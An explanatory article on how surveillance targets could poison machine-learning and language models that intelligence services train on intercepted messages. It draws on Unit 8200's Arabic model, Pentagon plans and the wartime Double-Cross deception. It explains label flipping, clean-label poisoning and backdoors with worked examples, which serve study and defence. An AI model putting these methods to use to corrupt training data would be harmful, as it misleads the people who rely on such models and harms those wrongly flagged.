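# Poisoning intelligence models trained on material the adversary produces

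## How a surveilled party's own words and acts become training data

Data poisoning means producing or altering training data in order to change what a machine-learning model learns. Such a model is a program whose internal numbers are adjusted during training until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Much of the research on poisoning concerns data that strangers can reach, such as public web pages or files that anyone may upload. Intelligence services also train models on intercepted calls and messages, captured documents and records of movement, which are produced by the people they are watching. Here, a collecting service is an organisation that gathers such material and trains a model on it. The surveillance target is the person, group or state it watches, and its collection is the material it holds.

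Intelligence services disclose little about their models, but some of the practice is on the public record. In 2021 the law committee of France's Assemblée nationale considered a bill whose article 8 allowed data from intelligence techniques to be used for research and development, which covers more than model training. The bill let services keep the data for this purpose for up to five years. *Amendement no CL194* (Acquaviva, Molac and Lassalle, 2021) would have reduced the limit to four years, but it failed. In Britain, *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) examined the rules on bulk personal datasets, which are files on large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to an intelligence service. According to Computing's account of the review's findings, *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, the agencies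 were already training models on these files. Targets write little of what such files contain, but they write nearly all of what a service intercepts from them. Israel's Unit 8200 has reportedly trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations.

### One message, from phone to model

Suppose a man under surveillance texts his cousin that he will bring the van on Thursday. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) describes the first part of the path such a message takes in American practice. Equipment extracts the signal by turning it into a digital stream and picking out the text. The man chose to use a phone, and he chose which phone, the recipient, the hour and the words, but he has no say in where the service listens.

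A filter then selects what to keep using a "discriminant", a precise description of the wanted items. The council's examples include all calls from France to Yemen and all emails containing the word "nuclear". The man's phone number or choice of words may match the discriminant by accident or because he has guessed what the service looks for. Whatever passes the filter goes into a database, and the council counts it as collected only at this point. After that, the man can no longer edit or withdraw it.

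In the council's account, analysts now query the database and report what they find. A service that trains models also draws its training data from this database. Engineers choose a subset, remove duplicates, put everything into one format and set some of it aside for testing. The man doesn't make these choices, but he affects his share of the resulting data by writing more or less. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that this cleaning may remove the irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

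A phone call needs transcription at this stage, and a message in dialect may need translation. The man's accent, slang and private names for things will cause mistakes, but he cannot choose which ones. The message then needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give for it. How much he can influence the label depends on who supplies it, and services have several ways of labelling messages.

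The surveilled party does not choose the training algorithm or its settings, and he does not see the resulting model. But once the model is in use, it scores new messages, including more of his own, and the service later retrains it on newly collected data. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) observes that systems that keep training to follow a changing world give an adversary a continuing opportunity to contribute data. An intelligence service may also have a further feedback loop. If it uses the model's scores to choose which messages analysts read, and the analysts' judgements as labels for the next round of training, an early mistake can determine what evidence the service later has for correcting it.

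### How two added messages move a decision line

When examples come with labels, training is a search for the model with the smallest average error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts it in terms of minimising a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. For n examples the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where xᵢ is a message, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's answer and ℓ the penalty. Who wrote xᵢ, and why, appears nowhere in the formula.

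A toy classifier with ten training examples can show the consequence. Each message's score is the number of words in it about vehicles and roads. Five routine messages score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Five operational messages, which concern a planned attack, score 6, 9, 9, 10 and 10. The model can only draw a line on this scale and label everything above it operational. Every error counts equally. A line at 5 makes no errors. Then two more messages arrive with scores of 7 and 8, both labeled "routine".

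| Where the line falls | Errors on the original ten | Errors on all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Between 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Between 6 and 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 7 and 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Between 8 and 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 9 and 10 | 3 | 3 |

The best line has moved from about 5 to about 8.5. The old model would have flagged an operational message with a score of 7 or 8, but the new one passes it as routine. The new model also misses the operational message that scored 6, even though it was in the training data from the start, because the procedure minimizes errors and a line low enough to catch that message would produce two errors instead of one.

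The effect of the added messages depends heavily on where they fall. Two extra routine messages with a score of 1 would not have moved the line. Neither would two operational messages with that score, because any line low enough to catch them would misclassify all five of the original routine messages. If both additions are hostile, the contamination rate (the poisoned share of a dataset or of one class in it) is very high in this example, at 17% of all the messages and 29% of the routine ones.

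A single line must also give up one part of the scale to gain another. Deep neural networks don't have this constraint because they have far more adjustable numbers. They can memorise a few odd examples and still behave normally everywhere else. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason they are easier to tamper with unnoticed.

### Poisoning, evasion and deceiving an analyst

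If the man knows or suspects that a finished model is scoring his texts, he may write "the vegetables" where he means the van, to keep his score below the level that triggers an alert. This is evasion, which changes the input but leaves the model as it was, so the next man who mentions a van still triggers an alert. Poisoning changes the model itself, which affects how it scores his messages and everyone else's. He may also want an analyst to read the text and believe that something will happen on Thursday when it will not. That is ordinary deception, which depends on the analyst believing the text, whether or not the service has a model. Hershkovitz similarly contrasts poisoning, which can affect a user who never sees the manipulated material, with propaganda, which has to reach and persuade someone. A single false message can serve more than one of these purposes.

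*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) uses the older terms "causative" for attacks on training data and "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model. It holds that careful curation and a secure database can prevent causative attacks. A secure database protects an organisation whose data were sound until an intruder reached them. Encryption and access controls do nothing about a message that was already misleading when an intelligence service intercepted it, so a service that collects such messages has only curation to rely on.

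NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance until it is unusable, and usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only for a few chosen cases, such as messages about one courier. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only poisoning attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. This is difficult for most attackers, but a surveillance target meets part of the requirement by continuing to write, although he does not know which of his messages the service trained on.

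Poisoning can also use either wrong or correct labels. Label flipping gives training examples the wrong category. In clean-label poisoning, every example carries the label an honest annotator would give it, and the harm comes from the choice of examples. In NIST's example of this, which concerns malicious software, attackers submit files to a shared platform and outsiders label them with antivirus tools. Interception is similar, since the target supplies the message and the service usually supplies the label. The two additions to the toy classifier could be of either kind, and the line moves equally far in both cases. If the messages really concerned the attack and an analyst took them for small talk, the labels are flipped. If the man filled two honest messages about moving furniture with road words to shift the line, the labels are correct.

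*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that an attacker can poison a model even when its training examples are correctly labelled. The researchers attacked Polygraph, a system that derives signatures for computer worms from captured copies. One of its learners built its signature from every feature the copies shared. The captured copies were all genuine worms, but the researchers had given them extra features the worm did not need, so the signature missed later copies without those features. In their analysis, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines reached 33%. That figure applies to an unusually brittle rule, which requires every shared feature to be present, and does not carry over to models that average over their examples. NIST notes that almost all the more recent targeted clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct, have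 been tried only on images. An attacker can alter a pixel by an amount too small to see, which is not possible with a word in a text message.

### Who supplies the label

In the most familiar arrangement, an analyst reads each message and labels it. The target controls the message but can flip its label only by fooling the analyst. Analysts are slow, however. Newsome and colleagues describe the human who labels email as an "expensive" classifier, to be used sparingly to train an automated one. They add that the coarse rules sometimes used in place of human judgement produce both false positives and false negatives.

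A service can also take the label from a later event. If police arrest the man in March, his messages from January and February become examples of what people write before an arrest. He cannot forge an arrest record, but he has some influence over whether the event happens, because he can call off a meeting or go through with it. Using that influence would require him to give up a lot, though, and he has other reasons for what he does. The label also has a weakness he doesn't cause. It records what the police did, so a plotter whom nobody arrested goes into the other class.

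The third source is an identifier, such as a phone number or an email address. The National Research Council describes how counterterrorism analysts start from a "seed", an identifier that earlier intelligence has tied to a possible threat, and search outward from it. A list of seeds can also be used to label training data without anyone reading the messages, since every message from a listed number can be given that number's category. Everything the phone's owner sends from it then counts as an example of a target's behaviour, even a shopping list. If his brother borrows the phone, the brother's messages are labelled the same way, and those labels are wrong even though nobody has tampered with the database.

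A language model's training text supplies its own labels. Training hides the next word, has the model assign a probability to every candidate, and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If a surveilled man writes "I will bring the van on Thursday", the correct answer after "on" is "Thursday" because he wrote it. He provides both the input and the label, so he doesn't have to fool an annotator. Suppose 100 intercepted messages contain "I will bring the van on", and 60 continue with "Thursday" and 40 with "Friday". A model that uses only this phrase has the lowest average penalty when it assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Adding another 100 messages that all say "Friday" lowers the figure for "Thursday" to 30%.

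The difference between flipped and clean labels disappears here, because whatever the author wrote is by definition correct. But the author's power is limited, since the model learns from a false sentence that people on this network write such sentences, which is true. The falsehood does much more damage when somebody uses the model to answer questions about the world than when they use it to transcribe the network's slang. Language models are also trained in later stages on smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings, which again involve annotators. Hershkovitz counts each of these stages as a possible way in for an attacker, but grants that such attacks on deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

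### Sincere messages from a hostile author

Almost everything in a target's intercepted traffic is adversary-authored, meaning that he wrote it or did it, but very little of it need be poisoned. A man who texts his cousin about a van is usually just trying to communicate with his cousin, and his message is exactly what the service wants to learn from. Newsome and colleagues distinguish three kinds of teacher for a learning system. Most methods assume an indifferent teacher, such as nature, and some theoretical results assume a helpful one, but a system that learns from worms or spam has a malicious one. A surveillance target is usually indifferent but may turn malicious once he believes that a model is learning from him.

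The data may not show whether a change in behaviour is deliberate. In the earlier example of two routine messages with scores of 7 and 8, the line would still move to 8.5 if the man really was moving house and had no thought of any model. That shift would be correct, because road words would have become a poorer sign of an attack. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the assumption of stationarity, which is that training data come from the same distribution as the data the model will later classify. An adversary can break this assumption on purpose, but people also break it through ordinary changes such as moving house. A service that discarded every surprising message would therefore be left with an outdated model of its targets.

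Targets also write some material to mislead a human listener. A cover story meant for an eavesdropping analyst goes into the database with everything else, and a model trained on it may absorb the story. This doesn't meet the definition of poisoning, because nobody set out to change a model, but it can have the same effect on the model. A service that investigates only deliberate attacks on its models will overlook such material.

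The target is also limited in what he can write. A worm must carry the bytes that break into a machine, and Newsome and colleagues regard this as the defender's great advantage, because the software flaw determines those bytes and the worm's author cannot change them. Human communication has a weaker version of this constraint. If the target needs to tell his cousin when a van is coming, a message written to mislead the model must also make sense to the cousin, or be sent alongside another that does. Two people can loosen this constraint a great deal by agreeing on a code in advance, an option the worm's author does not have. An intelligence service cannot solve the problem by excluding material from hostile authors, because the target may have written every example in some categories, such as an armed group's internal messages.

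## A language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations

In March 2025 the Israeli sites +972 Magazine and Local Call and the British newspaper the Guardian published a joint investigation of a large language model being trained by Unit 8200, part of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The training data included millions of Arabic conversations that the unit had obtained through surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. The unit wanted these conversations because it could find few other examples of how the people it was monitoring speak. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* relies on named sources for some parts of the story and unnamed sources for others.

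### What named people confirmed

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, described it in a 2024 lecture at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv. He said his team wanted the largest dataset possible and set out to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The army had formed the team after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sayedoff recalled an early hope that AI agents would replace intelligence officers. Every five minutes, the agents would read everything Israel had collected and predict who the next terrorist would be.

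Progress was slow at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an internal, offline system. Sayedoff said that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of books, news and formal speech, and not the dialects that people speak. The directorate decided that it needed its own model, based, in his words, "on the dialects that hate us". The phrase attributes hostility to everyone who speaks those dialects, including people with no connection to an armed group.

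Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. The army's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions because of the "sensitive nature of the information" and said only that professionals oversee any use of technological tools through a rigorous process. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone checks the training data for deception.

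### What unnamed sources added

Three Israeli security sources with knowledge of the project told the journalists that the model existed. The figure of 100 billion words of Arabic comes from one source. +972 Magazine reports that the unit obtained this text "in part" through surveillance, but doesn't specify how much.

The other part may be large. If ten million conversations supplied all 100 billion words, they would average 10,000 words each, which is more than an hour of talk at an ordinary pace. Long message threads can reach that length, but most phone calls don't. At a more plausible 1,000 words each, the unit would need 100 million conversations. So either there are far more conversations than "millions" suggests, or much of the text comes from elsewhere. The source of the text matters for poisoning because the people under surveillance can influence only what they write or say.

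The unit probably has enough calls to choose from. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* quotes a separate investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources. The investigation found that Unit 8200 stores recordings of millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, on a cloud system that began operating in 2022. However, a stored call becomes a training example only if someone selects and transcribes it.

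A call telling a friend that you are waiting outside the school has no intelligence value, but one security source called it "gold" for training. A language model can learn grammar and slang from any conversation, and discussions of attacks are too rare to teach it a dialect. Transcripts of spoken Arabic and private chats are also scarce on the internet, so the unit could not simply download a substitute.

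A service that wants ordinary speech has much less reason to filter for suspicious words when it selects conversations, so almost anything a target says on a monitored phone could enter the training set. But his words will make up a much smaller share of that set than they would of a filtered one.

Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to classify information, transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew, and support keyword searches. According to two sources, the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that searches for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. The investigation describes only the large model as training on the dataset of millions of conversations, and doesn't identify the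 smaller models' training data.

The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024. When the investigation appeared, it was unclear whether the army had deployed the model or exactly how it would use it. +972 Magazine does not report how the engineers cleaned the text or whether they planned to retrain the model on newer calls.

### Which functions the recorded speakers could affect

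A single speaker would struggle to make the model worse at the dialect in general. If he speaks and writes 5,000 words a day and the unit captures all of them, he supplies about 1.8 million words a year, or 0.0018% of a 100-billion-word corpus. To teach the model a false meaning for a common word, he would need many other people to misuse it too, and by then the word's meaning would really have changed. He could more easily distort what the model learns about rare expressions. If only he and his cousin use a nickname for a village, the model learns about it only from them.

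Someone who avoids "troublemaking" words affects the next version of a classifier only if the unit retrains it on his messages, and the effect then depends on the labels, whose source the investigation doesn't identify. Arrests would make poor labels because commanders pick suspects from ever-growing lists, and one source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment for six months at a time without charge or trial. A classifier trained on those arrests would learn whom commanders chose, along with the mistakes of any earlier model that had drawn up their lists.

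The model is most open to influence when it answers questions about specific individuals, which the sources considered a key benefit. Goshen gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. Suppose that 20 messages in the corpus bear on that question and the two people wrote 18 of them. Those 18 messages are a negligible share of the training data but 90% of the evidence. A few false messages between the two people could change the model's answer without affecting its command of Arabic.

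How such a falsehood causes harm depends on the system's design. In one design, software searches the stored messages when an officer asks a question and passes the relevant ones to the model. A false message can then produce a false answer without changing the model, and the service can fix this by deleting the message. In the other, the model answers from what it learned in training. The service has no single record to delete, and the officer may not see which messages the answer came from. Goshen spoke of retrieving data scattered across several sources, which sounds more like the first design, but the investigation doesn't describe how the unit's system works.

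Goshen also conceded that these models often give answers that make no sense. If an officer reads in an answer that two men never met, the men may have lied, the transcription may be wrong or the model may have made it up. He is unlikely to know which unless he can check the original messages.

### Why a civilian corpus is different

Most of the people in this corpus were probably not trying to mislead anyone listening in. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the journalists that the information came from people "not suspected of any crime". They lie and exaggerate like everyone else, but for unrelated reasons, so their falsehoods rarely bias a model in the same direction. An organised opponent, however, can tell fifty people to use the same false phrase in the same month and explain to them what it really means.

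The volume of civilian speech protects some of the model's functions much better than others. Suppose the corpus contains 100 billion words, of which 100 million come from members of armed groups. If fifty members each write 5,000 misleading words a day for 20 days, they add 5 million words. That is about 0.005% of the corpus but nearly 5% of the armed groups' text. The dialect in the corpus would hardly change overall, but a function that relies on the groups' own messages, such as summarising their plans, could suffer. A few documents can also be enough to implant a narrow behaviour in a language model.

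Civilians can also change how they speak without anyone organising them. If people widely learn that the army searches calls for signs of anger, many will avoid the same words, if only to protect themselves, and a model retrained on their calls would detect less anger than people feel. Others might fill their calls with alarming words to spoil the model, and the service would struggle to tell them from people who were simply angry.

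A model's errors may also harm civilians more than the group that caused them. For example, if an armed group adopts "I'm waiting outside the school" as a signal, and analysts correctly label the messages that contain it as operational, a classifier trained on those messages may start to flag parents who write the same thing. Those parents may be arrested, while the group can switch to another phrase.

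The army might not notice such errors quickly. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the most pressing issue in the West Bank was the scale of the arrests the models made possible, not necessarily their accuracy. The same article cites earlier reporting on Lavender, an army program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Sources in that reporting said human review was a "rubber stamp", even though the army knew the program was wrong 10% of the time. If reviewers rarely overturn a model's output, they produce few of the corrections that would help engineers notice a poisoned model.

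### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

+972 Magazine reports that British agencies, like Unit 8200, were developing their own language models and that the CIA had built a ChatGPT-like tool for open-source information. Former British and American security officials told the journalists that Israel was taking greater risks in bringing AI into intelligence analysis.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The companies' models already answered questions in classified settings, but they were not trained on the material there. The magazine warns, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Engadget's *The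 Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that the training might give the military more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports a defence official's account of the plan, in which an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. That restriction protects secrets, but it could make poisoning harder to find, because the engineers who know the model best could rarely inspect its training examples. Unit 8200 reduced this problem by bringing in specialists from technology companies as reservists.

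The American training data would also differ from the Israeli data because it would consist of surveillance reports rather than raw intercepts. A surveillance report is usually an analyst's account of what a target said or did, so the target's words reach the model second-hand. The analyst may leave out an obvious lie or note that the speaker is unreliable, and a model trained on the report can learn from that caution. But if the lie fools the analyst, the model learns it as a professional judgement, whereas from a raw intercept it would learn only that somebody said it.

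The Pentagon intends to test the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. These tests can show whether the training works, but they would show little about the effect of misleading reports, because adversaries don't write the captions for satellite images, even if they can stage the scenes.

Later announcements concern the use of models on classified networks. OpenAI had already made such an agreement, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. On 1 May the Pentagon said it had reached deals with seven companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* counts eight, including Oracle. The military had been paying for prototypes since July 2025, and their intended uses included military intelligence, according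 to contracts described in Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). By early October 2026 no news outlet appeared to have reported that training on classified data had begun.

The Pentagon has shown that it can change models quickly. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it moved about 90% of its classified work from that company's models to others, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying he wants several suppliers. If the Pentagon starts training on classified reports, it may use the same collection for each supplier's model. Replacing a poisoned model would then achieve little unless somebody also found and removed the misleading reports.

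### Evidence of actual poisoning

Neither +972 Magazine nor The Decoder reports that anyone has poisoned the models they describe, which fits Hershkovitz's view that such attacks are still largely theoretical. Even a successful attack might never become public. The service would have to notice a wrong answer, trace it to particular messages, and show that the sender meant to change a model and not just to deceive the recipient. Publishing the finding would reveal to the sender that his method had worked and that the service was reading those messages.

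## Deception through channels known to be monitored, from Double Cross to Hamas

Targets were feeding false reports to the services that watched them long before those services trained models. During the Second World War, Britain's Security Service, MI5, took control of Germany's spies in Britain and chose what they reported to German intelligence. In this operation, known as the Double-Cross System, Germany was the collecting service and Britain was the target. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes it from the inside. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that coordinated the agents and wrote the book in 1945 as an internal report, with access to the files. He was describing his own committee's success, so his claims about the operation's effects need more caution than his account of its methods.

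### How MI5 ran Germany's agents

After the fall of France in June 1940, spies could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, which made them easier to catch. Many agreed to work for their captors, some to save their lives. An MI5 section then managed their communication with the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, by radio, letters in secret ink or meetings in neutral countries. MI5 says it turned 120 German agents. Masterman mentions about 120 personal files but adds that many of the cases never developed.

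A new double agent had to earn the Germans' trust before he could mislead them. This took months and often years, during which he was a liability to the British. He had to answer the Germans' questions, mostly truthfully, using only information a real spy could have found. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the agent or a substitute there to collect the information as a spy would.

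From January 1941, the Twenty Committee decided which true facts Britain could safely give away through its double agents. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Its initial instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, were "to keep our agents sufficiently well fed with accurate information". The committee brought together MI5, the armed services and civilian departments, and met weekly until May 1945, 226 times in all. If an agent prepared a report on an airfield, the Air Ministry might strike out three-quarters of it, and his case officer had to make a convincing message from the rest. The committee also compared the agents' reports, because the Germans might distrust agents who contradicted one another or agreed too closely.

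Masterman lists the agents as one of six sources of German information on Britain. The others included aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio signals and prisoners of war, and any of them could expose a false report.

### Decrypted messages as feedback

The British could check how the Germans received the agents' reports by reading decrypted German messages, which Masterman calls "secret sources". These showed that the Abwehr was passing the reports on to Berlin, that Berlin believed them and that most competing reports carried less weight. The National Archives holds a series of the decrypts, known as ISOS and ISK, with wartime studies of the German secret services. Agent Garbo's *British official records* lists a separate file that compares the decrypts with the deceptive material MI5 had sent.

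The British also got cruder feedback from the Germans' questions, which showed what the Germans did not know, and from their payments, which roughly indicated how far they trusted each agent. The Germans spent about £85,000 on the agents between 1940 and 1945.

The decrypts influenced which double agents the British used. Brutus, a Polish officer, had run a secret organisation in occupied France until the Germans caught him. After he agreed to work for them, they let him "escape" to Britain in 1942, where he told the British everything. MI5 worried that the Germans expected him to change sides again. If so, they could assume his messages were false and use the false invasion target to work out the true one. In January 1944 the decrypts showed that the Germans trusted him, and the British cleared him to take part in the deception for the Normandy landings.

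### Garbo's reporting record

The agent the Germans came to value most began with no access to real information. Juan Pujol García, the Spaniard whose codename gives MI5's *Agent GARBO* its title, persuaded the Abwehr in 1941 that he was going to England. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports there using a guidebook, a map of England and an out-of-date railway timetable. He invented three subagents, but their expense accounts made little sense because he could not convert pence into shillings.

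The Germans believed Garbo even though he had no record of truthful reporting. Masterman's explanation is that Garbo told them what they expected to hear and that his guesses were often close to the truth. In early 1942, decrypted messages showed the Germans making elaborate preparations to intercept a convoy from Liverpool to Malta. The British learned only later that Garbo had invented the convoy. His early success suggests that a source doesn't need a truthful record if the reader cannot check his reports and already half believes them.

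MI5 brought Garbo to England in April 1942. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, ran an imaginary network that reported from Britain, North Africa and Canada. One invented subagent lived in Liverpool, where a real spy would have seen too much of the preparations for the Allied landings in North Africa. To explain the subagent's sudden silence, Garbo reported that he had fallen ill and died. MI5 placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

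By August 1944 Garbo's network had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long radio messages. He had started using a radio only in March 1943, so the network averaged about four radio messages a day. The Germans had paid him some £20,000.

The deception for Normandy relied on this record. The Allies could not hide that they were about to invade France, so they tried to make the Germans expect the attack later than it came, and further east, in the Pas de Calais. After the landings, the agents were to present Normandy as a first attack, with a heavier one to follow. Garbo, Brutus and others reported the locations and badges of a partly imaginary army group in south-east England, and left the Germans to infer the plan. When real units that the agents had described turned up in France, the Germans could confirm those reports by questioning prisoners, which made them more willing to believe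 the reports on units that did not exist. An intelligence service that tests a model only on cases it can verify could be misled in the same way about the rest.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Britain had held 75 divisions on D-Day, when the true figure was about 50. He added that none of the south-eastern group was fighting in Normandy, so the landings must be a diversion. Two days later Berlin told Madrid that all of Garbo's reports over the past week had proved correct. Masterman says that two German armoured divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais immediately after the message of 9 June, and that about seven divisions stayed there for a fortnight when they might have gone to Normandy. But the Germans were also picking up fake radio traffic and seeing dummy landing craft, and Masterman considers it pointless to divide the credit between these methods.

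### Bombs, rockets and a false average

Using the agents against German missiles comes closer to data poisoning, because the Germans combined many reports into a single number. From June 1944 they fired V-1 flying bombs at London, and they needed to know where the bombs fell to correct their aim. Most were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The agents exaggerated the number that fell in the north and west and, where possible, kept quiet about those in the south and east. The Germans would then think they were overshooting and shorten the range further. Leaving out true reports resembles clean-label poisoning, since it shifts an average even if every remaining report is accurate.

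The method used against the V-2 rockets, which followed in September, resembled label flipping. The Germans could calculate when each rocket landed but not exactly where. The agents reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. A German officer who matched those times to launches would therefore have assigned the wrong landing point to each rocket. Over four weeks in early 1945, the true average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it was well outside London. Masterman cites a captured map on which the Germans had used agents' reports to place the average near Charing Cross. The map shows that they accepted the false data, but not that the data caused all of the drift.

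The British also had to allow for reports they did not control. Ostro, a German source in the Iberian peninsula, was sending Berlin fabricated reports from nonexistent agents in England. The British plotted Ostro's V-1 reports and adjusted their own to bring the combined average to the point they wanted. If Ostro sent ten reports averaging 3 miles short of that point, for example, thirty controlled reports would have to average 1 mile beyond it, since (10 × −3 + 30 × 1) ÷ 40 = 0. If the British did not know about Ostro and centred their own reports on the desired point, the overall average would fall three-quarters of a mile short.

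### What Hamas did before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 several thousand Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel and took the country by surprise. Within a week, security officials told the *New York Times* that militants had posted messages on private channels they knew Israel was monitoring, saying they were not preparing to attack. Business Insider's *Hamas duped Israel into thinking it wasn't planning an attack* (2023) relays their account. If their account is right, Hamas used the same technique as Double Cross, but through channels that Israel had tapped rather than set up itself.

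A source close to Hamas also claimed a deliberate campaign, according to a Reuters report summarised in Firstpost's *Hamas deceived Israel for years. Know how*. He said the group had spent months giving the public the impression that it did not want a fight. Both accounts come from people with something to gain, because Israeli officials look less negligent if the enemy was exceptionally cunning, and Hamas benefits from the same reputation. The Hamas source also describes a public impression, so his account doesn't confirm what anybody wrote on a monitored channel.

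Accounts agree more about what Hamas kept off those channels. The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (2023) reports that a handful of leaders knew the plan and that the fighters received their orders mainly by word of mouth on the morning of the attack. Security sources told The Jerusalem Post that two of those leaders, Mohammed Deif and Yahya Sinwar, knew Israel was watching them closely and passed messages covertly. This secrecy could have made the intercepted traffic misleading without a single false message. Thousands of fighters who had heard nothing about an attack would have sounded calm because they were, and a model trained on their conversations would have learned that nothing was coming.

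Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. A senior security official told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas had carried out "a perfect deception exercise". Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, attributes the surprise mainly to what Israelis already believed and wanted. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023, and Israeli analysts concluded that it was deterred. Stein adds that overconfidence in technology and poor communication inside the intelligence agencies protected that belief, and that the government had political reasons not to question it. Hamas may have held back to deceive Israel, because it was not ready, or for both reasons.

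Israel also missed evidence that had nothing to do with false messages. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a "waste of effort", according to JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios, among other intel failures*. Egyptian intelligence said it had repeatedly warned Israel of "something big", as the Modern War Institute notes. When Hamas switched on Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet security service was monitoring, officers were used to reading this as a drill, according to Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024). False reassurance may still have helped Hamas, but it would have reinforced a belief Israeli leaders already held.

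### Comparing these operations with poisoning

| Step | Double Cross | Hamas, as officials describe it | Poisoning a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a channel the other side reads | The Germans had recruited the agents and sent them questions | Militants knew that Israel monitored certain private channels | The target expects the service to train on his messages |
| Build credibility | Months or years of mostly true reports | Ordinary traffic and apparent restraint | Often unnecessary |
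| Insert misleading content | Imaginary divisions and false impact times | Messages denying any plan to attack | Examples chosen to change the model's answers |
| Check the effect | Decrypts, questions, payments and troop movements | Israeli statements and deployments | The model's behaviour, if the target can observe it |

Credibility matters less when deceiving a model because ordinary training doesn't take authorship into account, unless engineers select or weight the data by source. A surveillance target is also genuine already, so he doesn't have to give away secrets to appear so, the way the British did.

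A single report can influence a human reader much more than it can influence a model. Garbo's message of 9 June reached German commanders while they were deciding where to send their divisions. A message in a training set has no effect until the intelligence service next trains the model, and then a very large number of other messages usually dilute its effect.

The larger difference is in how easily the service can undo the deception once it discovers it. An analyst who learns that an agent has lied can reread his reports and discard them, but a trained model carries the combined influence of many examples that no one rereads. Some wartime intelligence had a similar weakness. An agent called Tate told the Germans, piece by piece, about minefields that did not exist, and they closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines. A submarine captain saw the closed area but not the reports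 behind it, though a staff officer who came to distrust Tate could still have traced the closure to him.

People can reconsider whether to trust a source, but they do not always do so. MI5 once deliberately made obvious mistakes in running one agent, hoping that the Germans would recognise him as a fake and conclude that MI5's better-run agents were real. The Germans went on trusting him. Masterman explains that an Abwehr officer's standing, and probably his income, depended on his agents, so he defended them against doubts from Berlin.

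### Control and feedback today

MI5 controlled nearly every German agent in Britain and could read much of what the Germans wrote about them. Masterman did not expect Britain ever to be so lucky again. Even so, the system almost collapsed in May 1944, when the Germans seized an Abwehr officer who was secretly helping the British and knew enough to expose several of MI5's double agents.

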